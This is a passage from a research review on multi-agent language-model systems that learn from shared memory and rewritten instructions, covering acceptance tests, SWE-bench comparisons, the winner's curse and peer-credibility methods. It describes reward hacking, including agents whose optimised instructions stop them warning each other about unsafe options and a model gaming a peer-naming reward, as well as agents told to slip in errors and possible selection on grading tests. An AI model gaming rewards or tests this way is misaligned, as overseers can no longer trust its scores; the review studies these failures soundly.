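| Workers' caps | Rounds | Best possible | ε-greedy | Agents without memory | SRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8 | 15 | 120 | 113.1 | 115.0 | 118.4 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 20 | 160 | 157.4 | 158.0 | 159.2 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 20 | 180 | 170.9 | 174.0 | 177.3 |

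SRMA came within 2% of the best possible reward every time. It cut the average shortfall from 4.33 points without memory to 1.70.

This experiment provides little evidence about the acceptance test, because it compares agents with a checked memory to agents with no memory. An unchecked memory might have done just as well, since the workers mostly need a record of the caps they have found. The game also left little room for improvement. In all three versions, the gain from memory was smaller than the standard deviation of the scores without it.

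### Cooking with and without a check

The second game, Overcooked, is a better test because it includes unchecked reflection and a text-only judge. Two agents share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can in 200 steps. One layout is so cramped that the agents block each other, another rewards specialising, and the third makes them compete for shared pots. The verifier is the simulator mentioned earlier, which finds the fewest steps to the next delivery.

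All the methods had the same budget of moves and model calls. Each delivery earns 20 points, so these are the average numbers of deliveries:

| Layout | Greedy baseline | No memory | Every lesson kept | Text-only judge | SRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped kitchen | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Specialised roles | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Shared pots | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

SRMA made two or three more deliveries than the text-only judge, a gain of 14% to 30%. It also delivered the first dish sooner, after 22 to 32 steps depending on the layout, compared with 26 to 45 for the judge. The standard deviation in deliveries between runs was about one for SRMA and two for the judge. With five runs each, SRMA's two-delivery lead in the cramped kitchen is less certain than its three-delivery leads elsewhere.

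Unchecked reflection did better than no memory in every layout, so the useful lessons outweighed the harmful ones. The text-only judge improved on unchecked reflection. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers only cases where the text gives no clue about which lesson is right.

The simulator encodes every rule of the kitchen and can calculate the consequences of each move exactly, so these results are close to the best an acceptance test could achieve. Few practical tasks have a verifier this good.

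### Which lessons each test lets through

Chen and colleagues also counted how many harmful and helpful lessons each method accepted. They classed a lesson as harmful if it raised the risk measured by an independent evaluation, which could give a different result from the verifier used in the acceptance test.

| Method | Harmful lessons accepted | Helpful lessons accepted | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
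| No reflection | – | – | 0.65 |
| Every lesson kept | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text-only judge | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| SRMA | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

SRMA accepted fewer harmful lessons and more helpful ones than the text-only judge. A judge that was only stricter would have accepted fewer of both, as cautious agents do when they ignore their peers, so the verifier must have supplied information that the text-only judge lacked.

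If the model proposed equal numbers of harmful and helpful lessons, about a third of the lessons the text-only judge kept would be harmful, compared with about one in fifteen for SRMA. SRMA still accepted 6.2% of harmful lessons because its verifier sometimes disagreed with the independent evaluation.

The text-only judge blocked 65.5% of the harmful lessons, but also 27.2% of the helpful ones. This puts it between the weaker and the stronger filters that Hu simulated for revised answers.

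When every lesson was kept, the final risk was 0.42. This is not necessarily the error floor from the theory, because the final value alone doesn't show whether more rounds would have lowered the risk further.

### Repairing real software

The games are small, so Chen and colleagues also tested the whole system on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues users reported on GitHub. An agent receives the issue and the program's code and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch solves the problem. According to the SWE-bench website, human annotators checked that the 500 tasks in its Verified set are clear and solvable and that the tests are correct.

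In the full system, two workers share the code and a workboard for up to three rounds, and the system submits the highest-scoring patch. Each worker is a copy of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model use a command line. The unchecked version has the same two workers but keeps every lesson.

| System | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers, every lesson kept | Kimi K2.5 | 58.4% |
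| One agent, public run | Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% |
| Two workers, SRMA | Kimi K2.5 | 72.2% |
| One agent | DeepSeek | 68.2% |
| Two workers, SRMA | DeepSeek | 71.4% |

With Kimi K2.5, the single agent solved 354 tasks, the unchecked team 292, and the checked team 361. The unchecked team did much worse than the single agent. Adding the check made up for the whole loss, but the checked team solved only seven more tasks than the single agent.

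Run-to-run variation could easily account for those seven tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They estimate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. The checked team's lead was 1.4 points. Even the 3.2-point lead with DeepSeek could be noise if each figure comes from a single run, but the 13.8-point gap between the checked and unchecked teams is far too large to be noise.

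The single-agent result with Kimi also comes from a public leaderboard, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. It does not appear unusually weak, since Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 70.0% for the same model in the same program. The DeepSeek comparison is better because Chen and colleagues ran both systems themselves with matched budgets.

False lessons may explain why the unchecked team did so badly, but two workers editing the same code can also interfere with each other's work. Testing a team with no shared memory would have helped separate these effects. If the unchecked team did not use test results to choose its final patch, some of the 13.8 points come from choosing better patches rather than from filtering lessons. The results table also marks the unchecked Kimi run as controlled but not the checked one, although the text describes their budgets as matched.

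The benchmark has become too easy for current models. Vals AI stopped running it on new models after Claude Opus 5, working alone in mini-SWE-agent, reached 97.0%. The experiment is still useful for comparing checked and unchecked teams, but it cannot show whether the check would help teams of the strongest models, which make far fewer mistakes to pass on.

### Whether the grading tests also chose the patch

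Chen and colleagues name the repository's test harness as the verifier, and the same harness decides whether a task counts as solved. They describe no separate tests for choosing the patch, so the system probably chose its patch with the tests that later graded it. However, the verifier may have run only the tests that already came with the code, while the grading used hidden ones.

A developer with a new bug has the program's existing tests, but not the ones that the maintainers will write once they know the correct fix. If the system used those later tests, which determine its grade, it reached 72.2% by making several attempts and checking them against the grading tests, and a developer might not get the same result. The reflecting model also receives the verifier's diagnosis, so the lessons could contain information from those tests.

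A fair comparison would then give a single agent the same advantage. Three groups have measured how much a single agent gains from several independent attempts when a task counts as solved if any attempt passes the grading tests. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) allowed two attempts in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) allowed eight in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, and Bjarnason and colleagues allowed five.

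| Model | One attempt | Any of several attempts | Number of attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 2 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 77.3% | 2 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 72.4% | 78.2% | 2 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 5 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% | 8 | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |

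For the three models that start near the level of Kimi K2.5, one extra attempt adds about 5 or 6 points. The checked teams, with two workers and up to three rounds, gained only 1.4 and 3.2 points over single agents. The comparison is rough because the models and programs differ. But if the patches were chosen using the grading tests, the teams probably did worse than two agents that never communicated.

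The small gains could also suggest that the system did not use the grading tests, because access to them should have helped more. This evidence is inconclusive, however, because losses from poor collaboration could have offset the benefit of using the tests.

The comparison between the checked and unchecked teams would also be less informative. An advantage of 13.8 points would still show that test results can prevent most of the damage from unchecked collaboration, but not how much a developer could prevent with the weaker tests available before a bug has a known fix.

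Sunkaraneni and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the grading results from the method that chose the patch. Language models criticised the eight patches and compared them in pairs, and the system submitted the winner. It solved 76.4% of the tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0%, and a perfect choice among the eight patches would have solved 79.0%, so the method achieved 78% of the possible improvement. In most of the failures, none of the eight patches was correct.

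Choosing without the grading tests does not always work so well. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three agents solved 76.1% of the tasks on average. A model choosing among their patches reached 78.2%, while a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%. The information available to the judge seems to matter. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave judges access to the program's code for a fixed set of patches by Qwen3.6 27B, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

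A fairer evaluation of SRMA would hide the grading tests until the end, give a single agent as many attempts as the team, and use the same method to choose among attempts in both cases. On tasks that one agent can complete alone, shared lessons must help the team enough to beat those independent attempts.

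## When the score accepts the wrong change

A change can pass an acceptance test and still make a team worse. Bai and Shi used GEPA to rewrite the instructions of whole teams, one agent at a time. They kept the new instructions only if they beat the old ones on a validation set, then compared the two versions on separate tasks. The largest gain was 24 points, from 60% to 84%, for a chain of agents that fill in function calls. The largest loss was 16 points, from 76% to 60%, for a group of agents that solved mathematics problems separately and then voted. Those agents never read each other's messages, so the new instructions alone caused the loss.

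In the main comparison of nine sets of tasks and four team layouts, the procedure raised the score in 16 of 36 cases, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 12. If the rule worked as described, the new instructions in all eight cases where the score fell had first scored higher than the old ones on the validation tasks.

The record gain of 24 points is weaker evidence than it looks. Every function-calling score is a multiple of four points, which suggests only 25 test tasks, so the gain would amount to six tasks. When Bai and Shi built the same kind of chain in another software framework, its score fell from 84% to 80%. The mathematics scores suggest about 100 test problems, so the 16-point loss is less likely to be due to chance, though it is also the worst of many results.

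### Tasks, message formats and team size

New instructions raised scores by an average of 4.3 points on tool use, 3.7 on programming and 1.3 on reasoning, across single agents and teams. Bai and Shi suggest that tool use and programming have definite steps that instructions can specify and programs can check, so one agent's improvement is more likely to remain after the work passes to the next agent. But SWE-bench repairs also have tests, and the average score there fell by 2 points. Most of the programming gain came from one set of exercises, where scores rose by 10 points.

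The format of the messages also seemed to matter. The average gain was 1.6 points when agents wrote freely, 2.4 when they filled in labelled fields, and 4.3 when many of the fields allowed only a fixed set of values. Much of that pattern comes from lower starting scores. Teams that wrote freely went from 21.1% to 22.8%, while teams with the strictest format went from 17.9% to 22.1% and still finished slightly behind. With MIPRO, another program that rewrites instructions, the strictest format finished ahead, at 24.1% against 21.3% for free writing.

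Larger teams gained less, with an average change of +2.4 points for two agents, +0.6 for four, −0.9 for eight and −2.1 for ten. Much of the decline came from teams in which an orchestrator and its workers answered encyclopedia questions, where the change went from +5 points with two agents to −12 with ten. Without that arrangement, the teams of eight would have gained slightly on average.

### How a worse change passes

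Bai and Shi's validation sets had 25 tasks each, so a single task was worth four points. A score on so few tasks depends heavily on which tasks they happen to be. If *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of tasks, the typical error of the measured accuracy is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a team with a true accuracy of 60% and 25 tasks, this is about 10 points.

If new instructions are exactly as good as the old ones, a rule that keeps whichever scores higher accepts the new ones with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the probability of a tie (*Masked Erosion*, 2026). With 25 tasks, 60% accuracy and independent errors, a tie happens about 12% of the time, so the rule accepts equally good instructions about 44% of the time. It still accepts instructions that lower the true accuracy to 55% about 31% of the time. Even if the true accuracy fell from 76% to 60%, a drop as large as the one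 on the mathematics problems, the rule would accept the new instructions about 8% of the time.

These are the odds for one proposal. GEPA tries many and returns the one with the highest validation score, which makes a lucky result much more likely.

### The luckiest candidate

Take 20 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and score each on 50 tasks. The typical error is now about 6.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores will on average be 1.87 typical errors above the true value:

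1.87 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.13

The winner will therefore appear about 73% accurate, although it is no better than the rest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Real candidates are rewrites of the same instructions and are tested on the same tasks, so they share some of their luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how often such candidates' answers differ. With values typical of the paper's runs, the lead due to luck in this example would be about 6 points instead of 13.

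Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Let *s* be the typical spread in the candidates' true accuracy and *e* the typical measurement error of each. In Hu and Tang's model, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that will hold up on new tasks is:

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If the true effects of changes have a spread of 3 points and the score has an error of 7, about 16% of a change's measured advantage is real. The best-scoring of 20 changes would then appear 14 points better than average but really be about 2 points better. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 tasks, the real share was between 1% and 51%.

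Those runs used small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, handling bank requests and solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instructions they would replace. When most rewrites are harmful, a larger share of those that pass do so by luck.

Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study. When they used 16 tasks to choose among rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA's own validation scores overstated its gains by up to 26 points with 16 tasks.

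The same error can lead researchers reviewing a finished search to think it discarded better instructions than it returned. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the instructions returned by 12 runs with all the others the runs had tried. On 1,000 test examples, the best of the others scored 2.1 points higher on average. When the researchers picked the best on one half of the examples and measured it on the other half, the advantage was −0.1 points.

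### Comparing on the same tasks

Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of the noise, because tasks that both get right or both get wrong can't show which is better. In the stock example, the narrower rule scored 30 out of 40 and the old instructions 27. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 40 questions, luck alone would produce a lead that large about a quarter of the time. On the same questions, they might differ on only three, with the new rule winning all of them. If neither version were better, the chance of the new rule winning all three would be one in eight. With five wins and no losses, the chance would be about 3%.

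A test of this kind normally needs a fixed number of tasks, because stopping as soon as the result looks good raises the chance of accepting a change that was only lucky. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) avoids this requirement by treating the comparison as a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on one task after another. The stake grows by half when only the new version succeeds and shrinks by half when only the old one does. The system accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the system can check after every task and stop early.

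Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins. The three wins in the stock example would bring the stake to only about 3.4, so PACE would reject the narrower rule for lack of evidence.

Shawn tested this with small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. The instructions contained a planted sentence that badly hurt performance, so removing it was a real, large improvement. The usual rule, which keeps whatever scored higher on 40 tasks, accepted this removal in most runs, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted did not help on 120 other tasks, and 10% to 33% did harm. PACE accepted only the removal. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, so much of the benefit comes from pairing.

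In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes. But its caution also led to a smaller gain when Shawn planted a milder sentence, 14 points compared with 18 for the usual rule.

### Stricter rules over a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so a run with 100 useless proposals could accept five of them. Most systems also first pick the best of several candidates on the same tasks, and reuse those tasks from round to round. According to Hu and Tang, the guarantee no longer holds if a system does either.

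Avoiding false acceptances does not always lead to better final instructions. None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried, including PACE, beat the usual rule over whole runs. One possible reason is that instructions with a lucky score are hard to replace. If instructions with a true accuracy of 60% have scored 73%, new instructions with a true accuracy of 66% will usually lose to them on the same tasks. The usual rule then becomes strict by accident and blocks real improvements along with harmful changes. Hu and Tang's measurements fit this explanation but do not separate it from other possible causes.

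Other groups report that stricter tests help. *TAME* (2026) describes a test called SAGE that led to higher final scores than the usual rule in all 20 of its settings. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) limits false acceptances across all rounds together and reports higher final scores than PACE. But Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions from 16 searches under a stricter rule, which required a higher average and limited how much success the agent could lose on tasks it had handled before. The original rules had kept the best candidate in 15 of the 16 searches, while the stricter rule kept it in only 6. How strict to be probably depends on how many proposals are good, which varies a lot between tasks and models.

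Using new tasks for every decision would stop a lucky score from carrying over, but few developers have enough graded tasks to do this. Hu and Tang drew new tasks each round in one setting, with three runs, and the final gain was no higher than without them.

Getting an unbiased estimate of the gain is easier than improving every decision. Hu and Tang recommend setting aside 64 tasks that play no part in any choice, and scoring the first and last instructions on them. This removes the overstatement on average, though a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. It works only if the developer uses those tasks once, because changing the search after a poor result and scoring it on the same 64 tasks again turns them into another validation set.

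### What the confidence rule demands

Chen and colleagues offer a rule for when the same memory can get a different score each time. The system scores the old memory and the candidate *K* times each and averages the results. For a chosen failure probability δ, it then calculates a margin of error:

*a* = √(ln(4/δ) / (2*K*))

The system accepts the candidate only if its average risk is more than 2*a* below the old memory's. With probability at least 1 − δ, both averages are within *a* of their true values, so an accepted candidate has a lower true risk than the old memory.

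The margin makes no assumption about how much the scores vary, except that they lie between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the worst case. With δ at 5%, the rule requires the following gaps:

| Runs of each memory | Smallest gap the rule accepts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 3,500 | 0.05 |

Many useful lessons would fail this test. If a lesson lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.30, the rule could be expected to detect the improvement only after about 900 runs with each memory.

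The failure probabilities also add up over the rounds. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, each round's failure probability can be only 0.25%, which raises the gap required with 100 runs to 0.38.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the system accepted lessons that made things worse. With one scoring run, it accepted 28.4% of them. With five, it accepted 6.8%, and the average task score rose from 245 to 312. An adaptive version, which varied the number of runs, accepted 7.1% and used 82 verifier calls instead of 225.

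The confidence rule with a 5% failure probability could not have produced the five-run result. With five runs, the rule requires a risk gap of 1.32, but risk lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. The rule would therefore have accepted nothing. Even a lesson that lowered the risk from 1 to 0 would pass only if the failure probability were set above about 33%.

The experiment probably used a simpler rule, such as accepting the memory with the lower average. A rough calculation supports this. Averaging five runs reduces the noise by a factor of √5, which would lower false acceptances from 28.4% to about 10% if all the harmful lessons were equally bad and the noise followed a bell curve. That is not far from the 6.8% observed. Chen and colleagues present the result as support for their rule. It shows that repeated scoring helps, but the guarantee does not cover the test they seem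 to have run.

### What the score leaves out

Repeated scoring cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. SRMA's verifier accepted 6.2% of the harmful lessons for this reason. For example, a verifier that checks only whether delivery figures add up will accept a correctly totaled report about the wrong warehouse, no matter how many times it runs.

An agent's average score can also rise when a change breaks tasks it used to solve. Wang and colleagues compared 16 automatically revised agents with their originals, running each agent eight times on every task. Every revised agent solved some tasks that its original never had, but failed all eight attempts at others that its original had solved. One banking agent's average success rose by 5.2 points, although it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover is luck, since an agent that solves a task one time in eight has about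 a one-in-three chance of failing all eight attempts. The searches that produced the revised agents used only 19 or 20 validation tasks, too few to show which abilities a change had damaged.

When agents read each other's messages, it makes sense to count harmful and beneficial revisions separately. More stubborn agents, for example, can raise the average simply because a test contains many misleading messages. A developer could require that neither rate gets much worse. But this makes the noise problem harder, because each rate depends on only part of the test. In the stock example, only 16 of the 40 questions can show a beneficial revision. According to *TAME*, several of the existing statistical tests compare a single average, and none of them limits the loss in any one category over a run.

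Reading the accepted instructions can reveal errors that the score does not. Bai and Shi publish the original and rewritten instructions for a manager agent that directs three workers on software repairs. The original lists three tools for delegating work to the workers. The rewritten version omits all three, adds tools for writing files and running commands, and includes a direction to rely strictly on this list. Bai and Shi write that the tools themselves did not change, so the new instructions apparently name tools the manager does not have and omit the ones it needs. Centralized teams of this kind still gained 3.3 points on the repairs, which would be one task out of 30.

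### When the environment changes

A score can be accurate when the system measures it and wrong later. Chen and colleagues tested this in their budget game by changing the workers' hidden caps from 3, 5 and 8 to 9, 5 and 4 partway through. Relying on the third worker was the best plan before the change, but afterwards it earned 4 points per round when 9 were possible.

Suppose the system saved a risk of 0 for the old plan and does not measure it again. A new plan that relies on the first worker also has a risk of 0 under the new caps. Because a tie counts as a failure, the system rejects the new plan and keeps the one that now loses 5 points per round. If the system measures the old plan's risk again, the new plan has a clearly lower risk and is accepted.

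The table shows how three versions coped. Regret is the total reward lost after the change, compared with the best possible plan.

| Version | Rounds until it detected the change | Rounds until it switched | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, old memory scored again | 1.2 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| Verifier, old score kept | 2.4 | 7.8 | 38.2 |
| Text-only judge | Not within 20 | – | 85.4 |

The text-only judge failed because the notes in memory had not changed. The verifier could detect the drop in rewards, but the outdated score slowed the switch.

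Scoring again helps only if the test reflects the new conditions. In the game, the verifier automatically used the new caps. A developer who scores instructions on last year's delivery records has to add recent cases, because rerunning the test on the old records won't reveal that a supplier has switched from boxes to single items.

### Learning a shortcut through the test

Instructions can also earn a high score by relying on an accidental pattern in the tasks. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game that shows this. Two agents each have a case with several options. The value of each option is visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. An agent can either pay to find out which option is unsafe in the other agent's case and post a warning, or answer a question of its own for a separate reward. The team succeeds if both agents finally choose the most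 valuable safe option.

In the version used for training, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, a pattern that could be found only by comparing cases. Malenfant used GEPA to rewrite the instructions of several models based on the game's score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and the share of opportunities in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. All three sets of instructions that GEPA produced included a rule to assume that the most valuable option is unsafe and take the next one.

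The agents had stopped informing each other, and the score rewarded this. A successful team in which both agents query for information earns 0.15 for correct choices and 0.50 for team success, minus 0.10 for the queries, for a total of 0.55. A team that guesses the unsafe options from the pattern avoids the query deduction and can also earn 0.35 for its own questions, for a total of 1.00.

Malenfant then froze the instructions and changed where the unsafe option appeared:

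| Muse Spark 1.1 | Original pattern | No link to value | Least valuable option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Instructions from GEPA | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

Fresh tasks from the same generator would not have revealed this problem, since they would contain the same pattern. The final score would not have revealed it either, because all three sets of instructions that GEPA produced with Claude Opus 4.8 reached 100%. One set told the agents to ask every time, and its score stayed at 100% when the pattern changed. The other two almost never led to a query, and their scores fell to 12.5% and then 0%.

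To remove the shortcut, Malenfant's method, CREDIT, trains on groups of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can solve them all. It also compares results with and without a query, and credits the query only if it improves the result in every version of the case. With CREDIT, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 asked, warned and succeeded every time under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. Opus also kept asking for information when the least valuable option was unsafe, although taking the most valuable one would have worked.

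A test of peer messages can contain the same kind of flaw. Suppose every incomplete summary in the stock questions happens to concern the northern warehouse. A rule to ignore summaries about that warehouse would pass the test and later reject correct ones. A developer could expose the rule by adding a copy of each question in which the northern warehouse holds all the stock, so that the same summary is complete.

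### Faulty cases in the records

The reflecting model can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure that had nothing to do with the instructions. *GEPA-Curator* gives the example of an agent that fails to buy something because the purchase button is temporarily broken. The reflecting model may add an instruction to look for other ways to pay, and that instruction then stays after the button works again.

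The researchers sorted tasks on a software-hosting website into four groups: easy ones, ones that better instructions could fix, impossible ones, and flaky ones that sometimes passed because the request was ambiguous or the judge was inconsistent. After GEPA trained on 16 fixable tasks mixed with easy ones, the agent solved nearly all of the fixable tasks. When the fixable tasks were mixed with impossible or flaky ones instead, it never solved more than 12 of the 16.

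An acceptance test gives only partial protection here. A flaky task adds noise to the score, so the test may accept a bad change or reject a good one. The test also runs after the reflecting model has written its proposal, so it cannot improve a proposal based on a broken button.

GEPA-Curator adds a model that reads the history of each task before the next round. The model skips tasks that always succeed, that fail for reasons outside the instructions, or that get different verdicts for similar work. It reconsiders skipped tasks later, because a task that was once too hard may become useful. The model also chooses which earlier successes to show next to the failures.

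On held-out tasks from four websites, average success rose from 78.7% with GEPA to 82.1% with GEPA-Curator when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reflecting and selecting, and from 79.5% to 84.5% when Claude Opus 5 did. A cheaper version of GEPA-Curator cost about 1.3 times as much as GEPA. With the same budget, GEPA-Curator scored higher than GEPA on seven of eight tests.

The researchers also measured each part separately. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, GEPA solved 38.0% of one set of test tasks. Selecting tasks raised this to 46.9%, supplying earlier successes raised it to 46.8%, and doing both raised it to 58.7%. The results on the software-hosting website show the same pattern, but they come from validation tasks also used to choose the instructions, so they may be inflated by instructions that happened to score well on those tasks.

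A simple rule that skips a task after three successes or three failures in a row scored 48.6% on that AppWorld test, about the same as the model's task selection. On the software-hosting website, it scored 81.8%, slightly below plain GEPA. AppWorld has a reliable evaluator, so pass and fail records are enough to decide which tasks to skip. On the website, a language model judged the results, and inconsistent verdicts look the same in those records as an agent still learning the task. The selecting model could read what the agent had done instead of relying only on those records.

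Wrong answer keys similarly corrupt records of peer influence. If the stored answer is out of date, an agent that accepts a correct message is recorded as making a harmful revision, and the reflecting model learns to distrust that message. An acceptance test that uses the same key will then approve the resulting rule. Manually checking a sample of the cases labeled harmful before any rewriting would catch some of these errors without extra runs of the team.

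## Filtering messages during a task when the answer is unknown

When a user asks a new question, the system has no known answer to score its agents against, so an agent must judge a peer's message by other means. It can examine the message itself, and it may also have the peer's record on earlier questions or access to the evidence behind the message. A filter that only rereads the conversation is limited by the model's self-knowledge, while a graded record or an original document can contain something the model did not know. Every filter also risks removing helpful messages along with harmful ones. For example, hiding all drafts from a reviewer lowered its accuracy.

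### Judging a peer by its record

An agent that cannot tell whether a claim is right may still know that the peer making it is usually right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, built a method on this idea. For each new question, the agent also has a record of five earlier questions and its peers' answers to them. It works in two stages:

1. The agent reads only the record and writes a profile of its peers. In the main version, it also names the most trustworthy one.
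2. The agent reads the profile, the new question and the peers' new messages, without the record, and gives its own answer.

The stages are separate because models tend to ignore the record when they see everything at once. The researchers trained small models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and then swapped the peers' roles in the test. When the peers explained their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by at most about 5 points, so the models were judging the new messages rather than the peers' records. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

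The paper's example record lists the peers' answers without marking which were right, so the agent has to grade them itself. It can still judge its peers better from several questions than from one. Suppose an agent grades an answer correctly 70% of the time and has one peer that is always right and one that is always wrong. If it guesses when the peers tie, it picks the better peer 70% of the time from a single question, and about 90% of the time from five questions if its errors are independent.

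This works less well when the agent can barely grade. On questions from many subjects, four of five models picked the one reliable peer among four more than 90% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, the two smallest models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A system that stored verified results in the record would avoid this problem.

In the harder of two tests, one peer always gave the correct answer and the other three made small errors that led to wrong ones. The same model wrote all four peers' messages, so their style gave little away. These are the results on the questions from many subjects when the peers showed their reasoning:

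| Model | Alone | Peers, no record | Peers and profile | Peers and profile, reliability reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

For the last column, the researchers made the trusted peer give a wrong answer. Three of the four models then did worse than they had alone, because they followed the trusted peer and ignored correct messages from peers with poor records. In a version where the peers gave only their answers and the profile did not have to include a favourite, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7%.

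The test had only 90 questions, and few real teams have a member that is always right. The gains were smaller when four different models acted as the peers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained about one point, or a single question.

### A reward that taught the wrong lesson

The small models were also trained, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for naming the reliable peer. Adding the second reward lowered accuracy when the model saw the record and the new messages together. With Qwen2.5 3B and peers that gave only answers, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% on mathematics questions and from 75.7% to 55.4% on programming questions.

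Zhou, Song and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without learning the intended skill. Here the model could search the new messages for clues about which peer is reliable and neglect the record. The two-stage method removes this shortcut because the model names a peer before it sees any new message. With both rewards, the two-stage version reached 81.1% on mathematics and 89.2% on programming.

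### Keeping a running score for each agent

A system can also keep one number for each agent and update it after every question. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start each agent with a default credibility, such as 0.5. After a question, the team receives a reward *r* between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and each agent receives a score *k* for its contribution to that answer. The agent's credibility *c* then becomes:

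*c* × (1 + η*kr*)

η sets how fast credibility changes. Suppose η is 0.2 and the team's answer was wrong, so *r* is −1. If two agents both start with a credibility of 0.5, the one that contributed most to the answer, with a contribution of 0.8, falls to 0.42, while one that argued against it, with a contribution of 0.1, falls only to 0.49. On later questions, the system gives credible agents more weight when it averages the answers, or it shows the credibility scores to a model that combines the answers.

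If the agents answer separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution with Shapley values, a formula from game theory. The system compares the reward with and without the agent's answer for every subset of the other agents, and takes a weighted average of the differences. If the agents talk to each other, each subset would need a new conversation, so a judge model reads the log and estimates the contributions instead.

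In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to slip in errors, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. In teams with random links, credibility scores raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by 10.5 percentage points on school mathematics, to 75.5%, and by 25.5 points on multiple-choice mathematics and statistics, to 43.0%. Most gains across models and tasks were between 5 and 20 points, but accuracy fell by 7 points in one case.

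The scores are only as good as the judge's verdicts, because the judge supplies the outside information. With Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge strong enough to avoid such errors might do better by answering the question itself. A plain majority vote also beat credibility scores on school mathematics, and they attribute this to errors in the contribution scores. The vote could succeed despite the hostile majority because some hostile agents switched to the correct answer during the discussion.

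Credibility scoring deletes no messages, which limits how much useful input the system can lose. But unless the system also uses the scores to decide which agents communicate with each other, a misleading agent can still persuade the others before the system combines their answers.

### Better choices of peer without better answers

Knowing which peers are useful does not always improve the answers. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which six agents each received one passage per question. The same two agents always received the useful passages, but none of the agents knew this. In each of three rounds, an agent read one peer's answer and revised its own. A program learned which peer to choose, using a reward calculated from the correct answer after every revision. A deployed system would not have this reward, so the experiments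 tested memory under favourable conditions.

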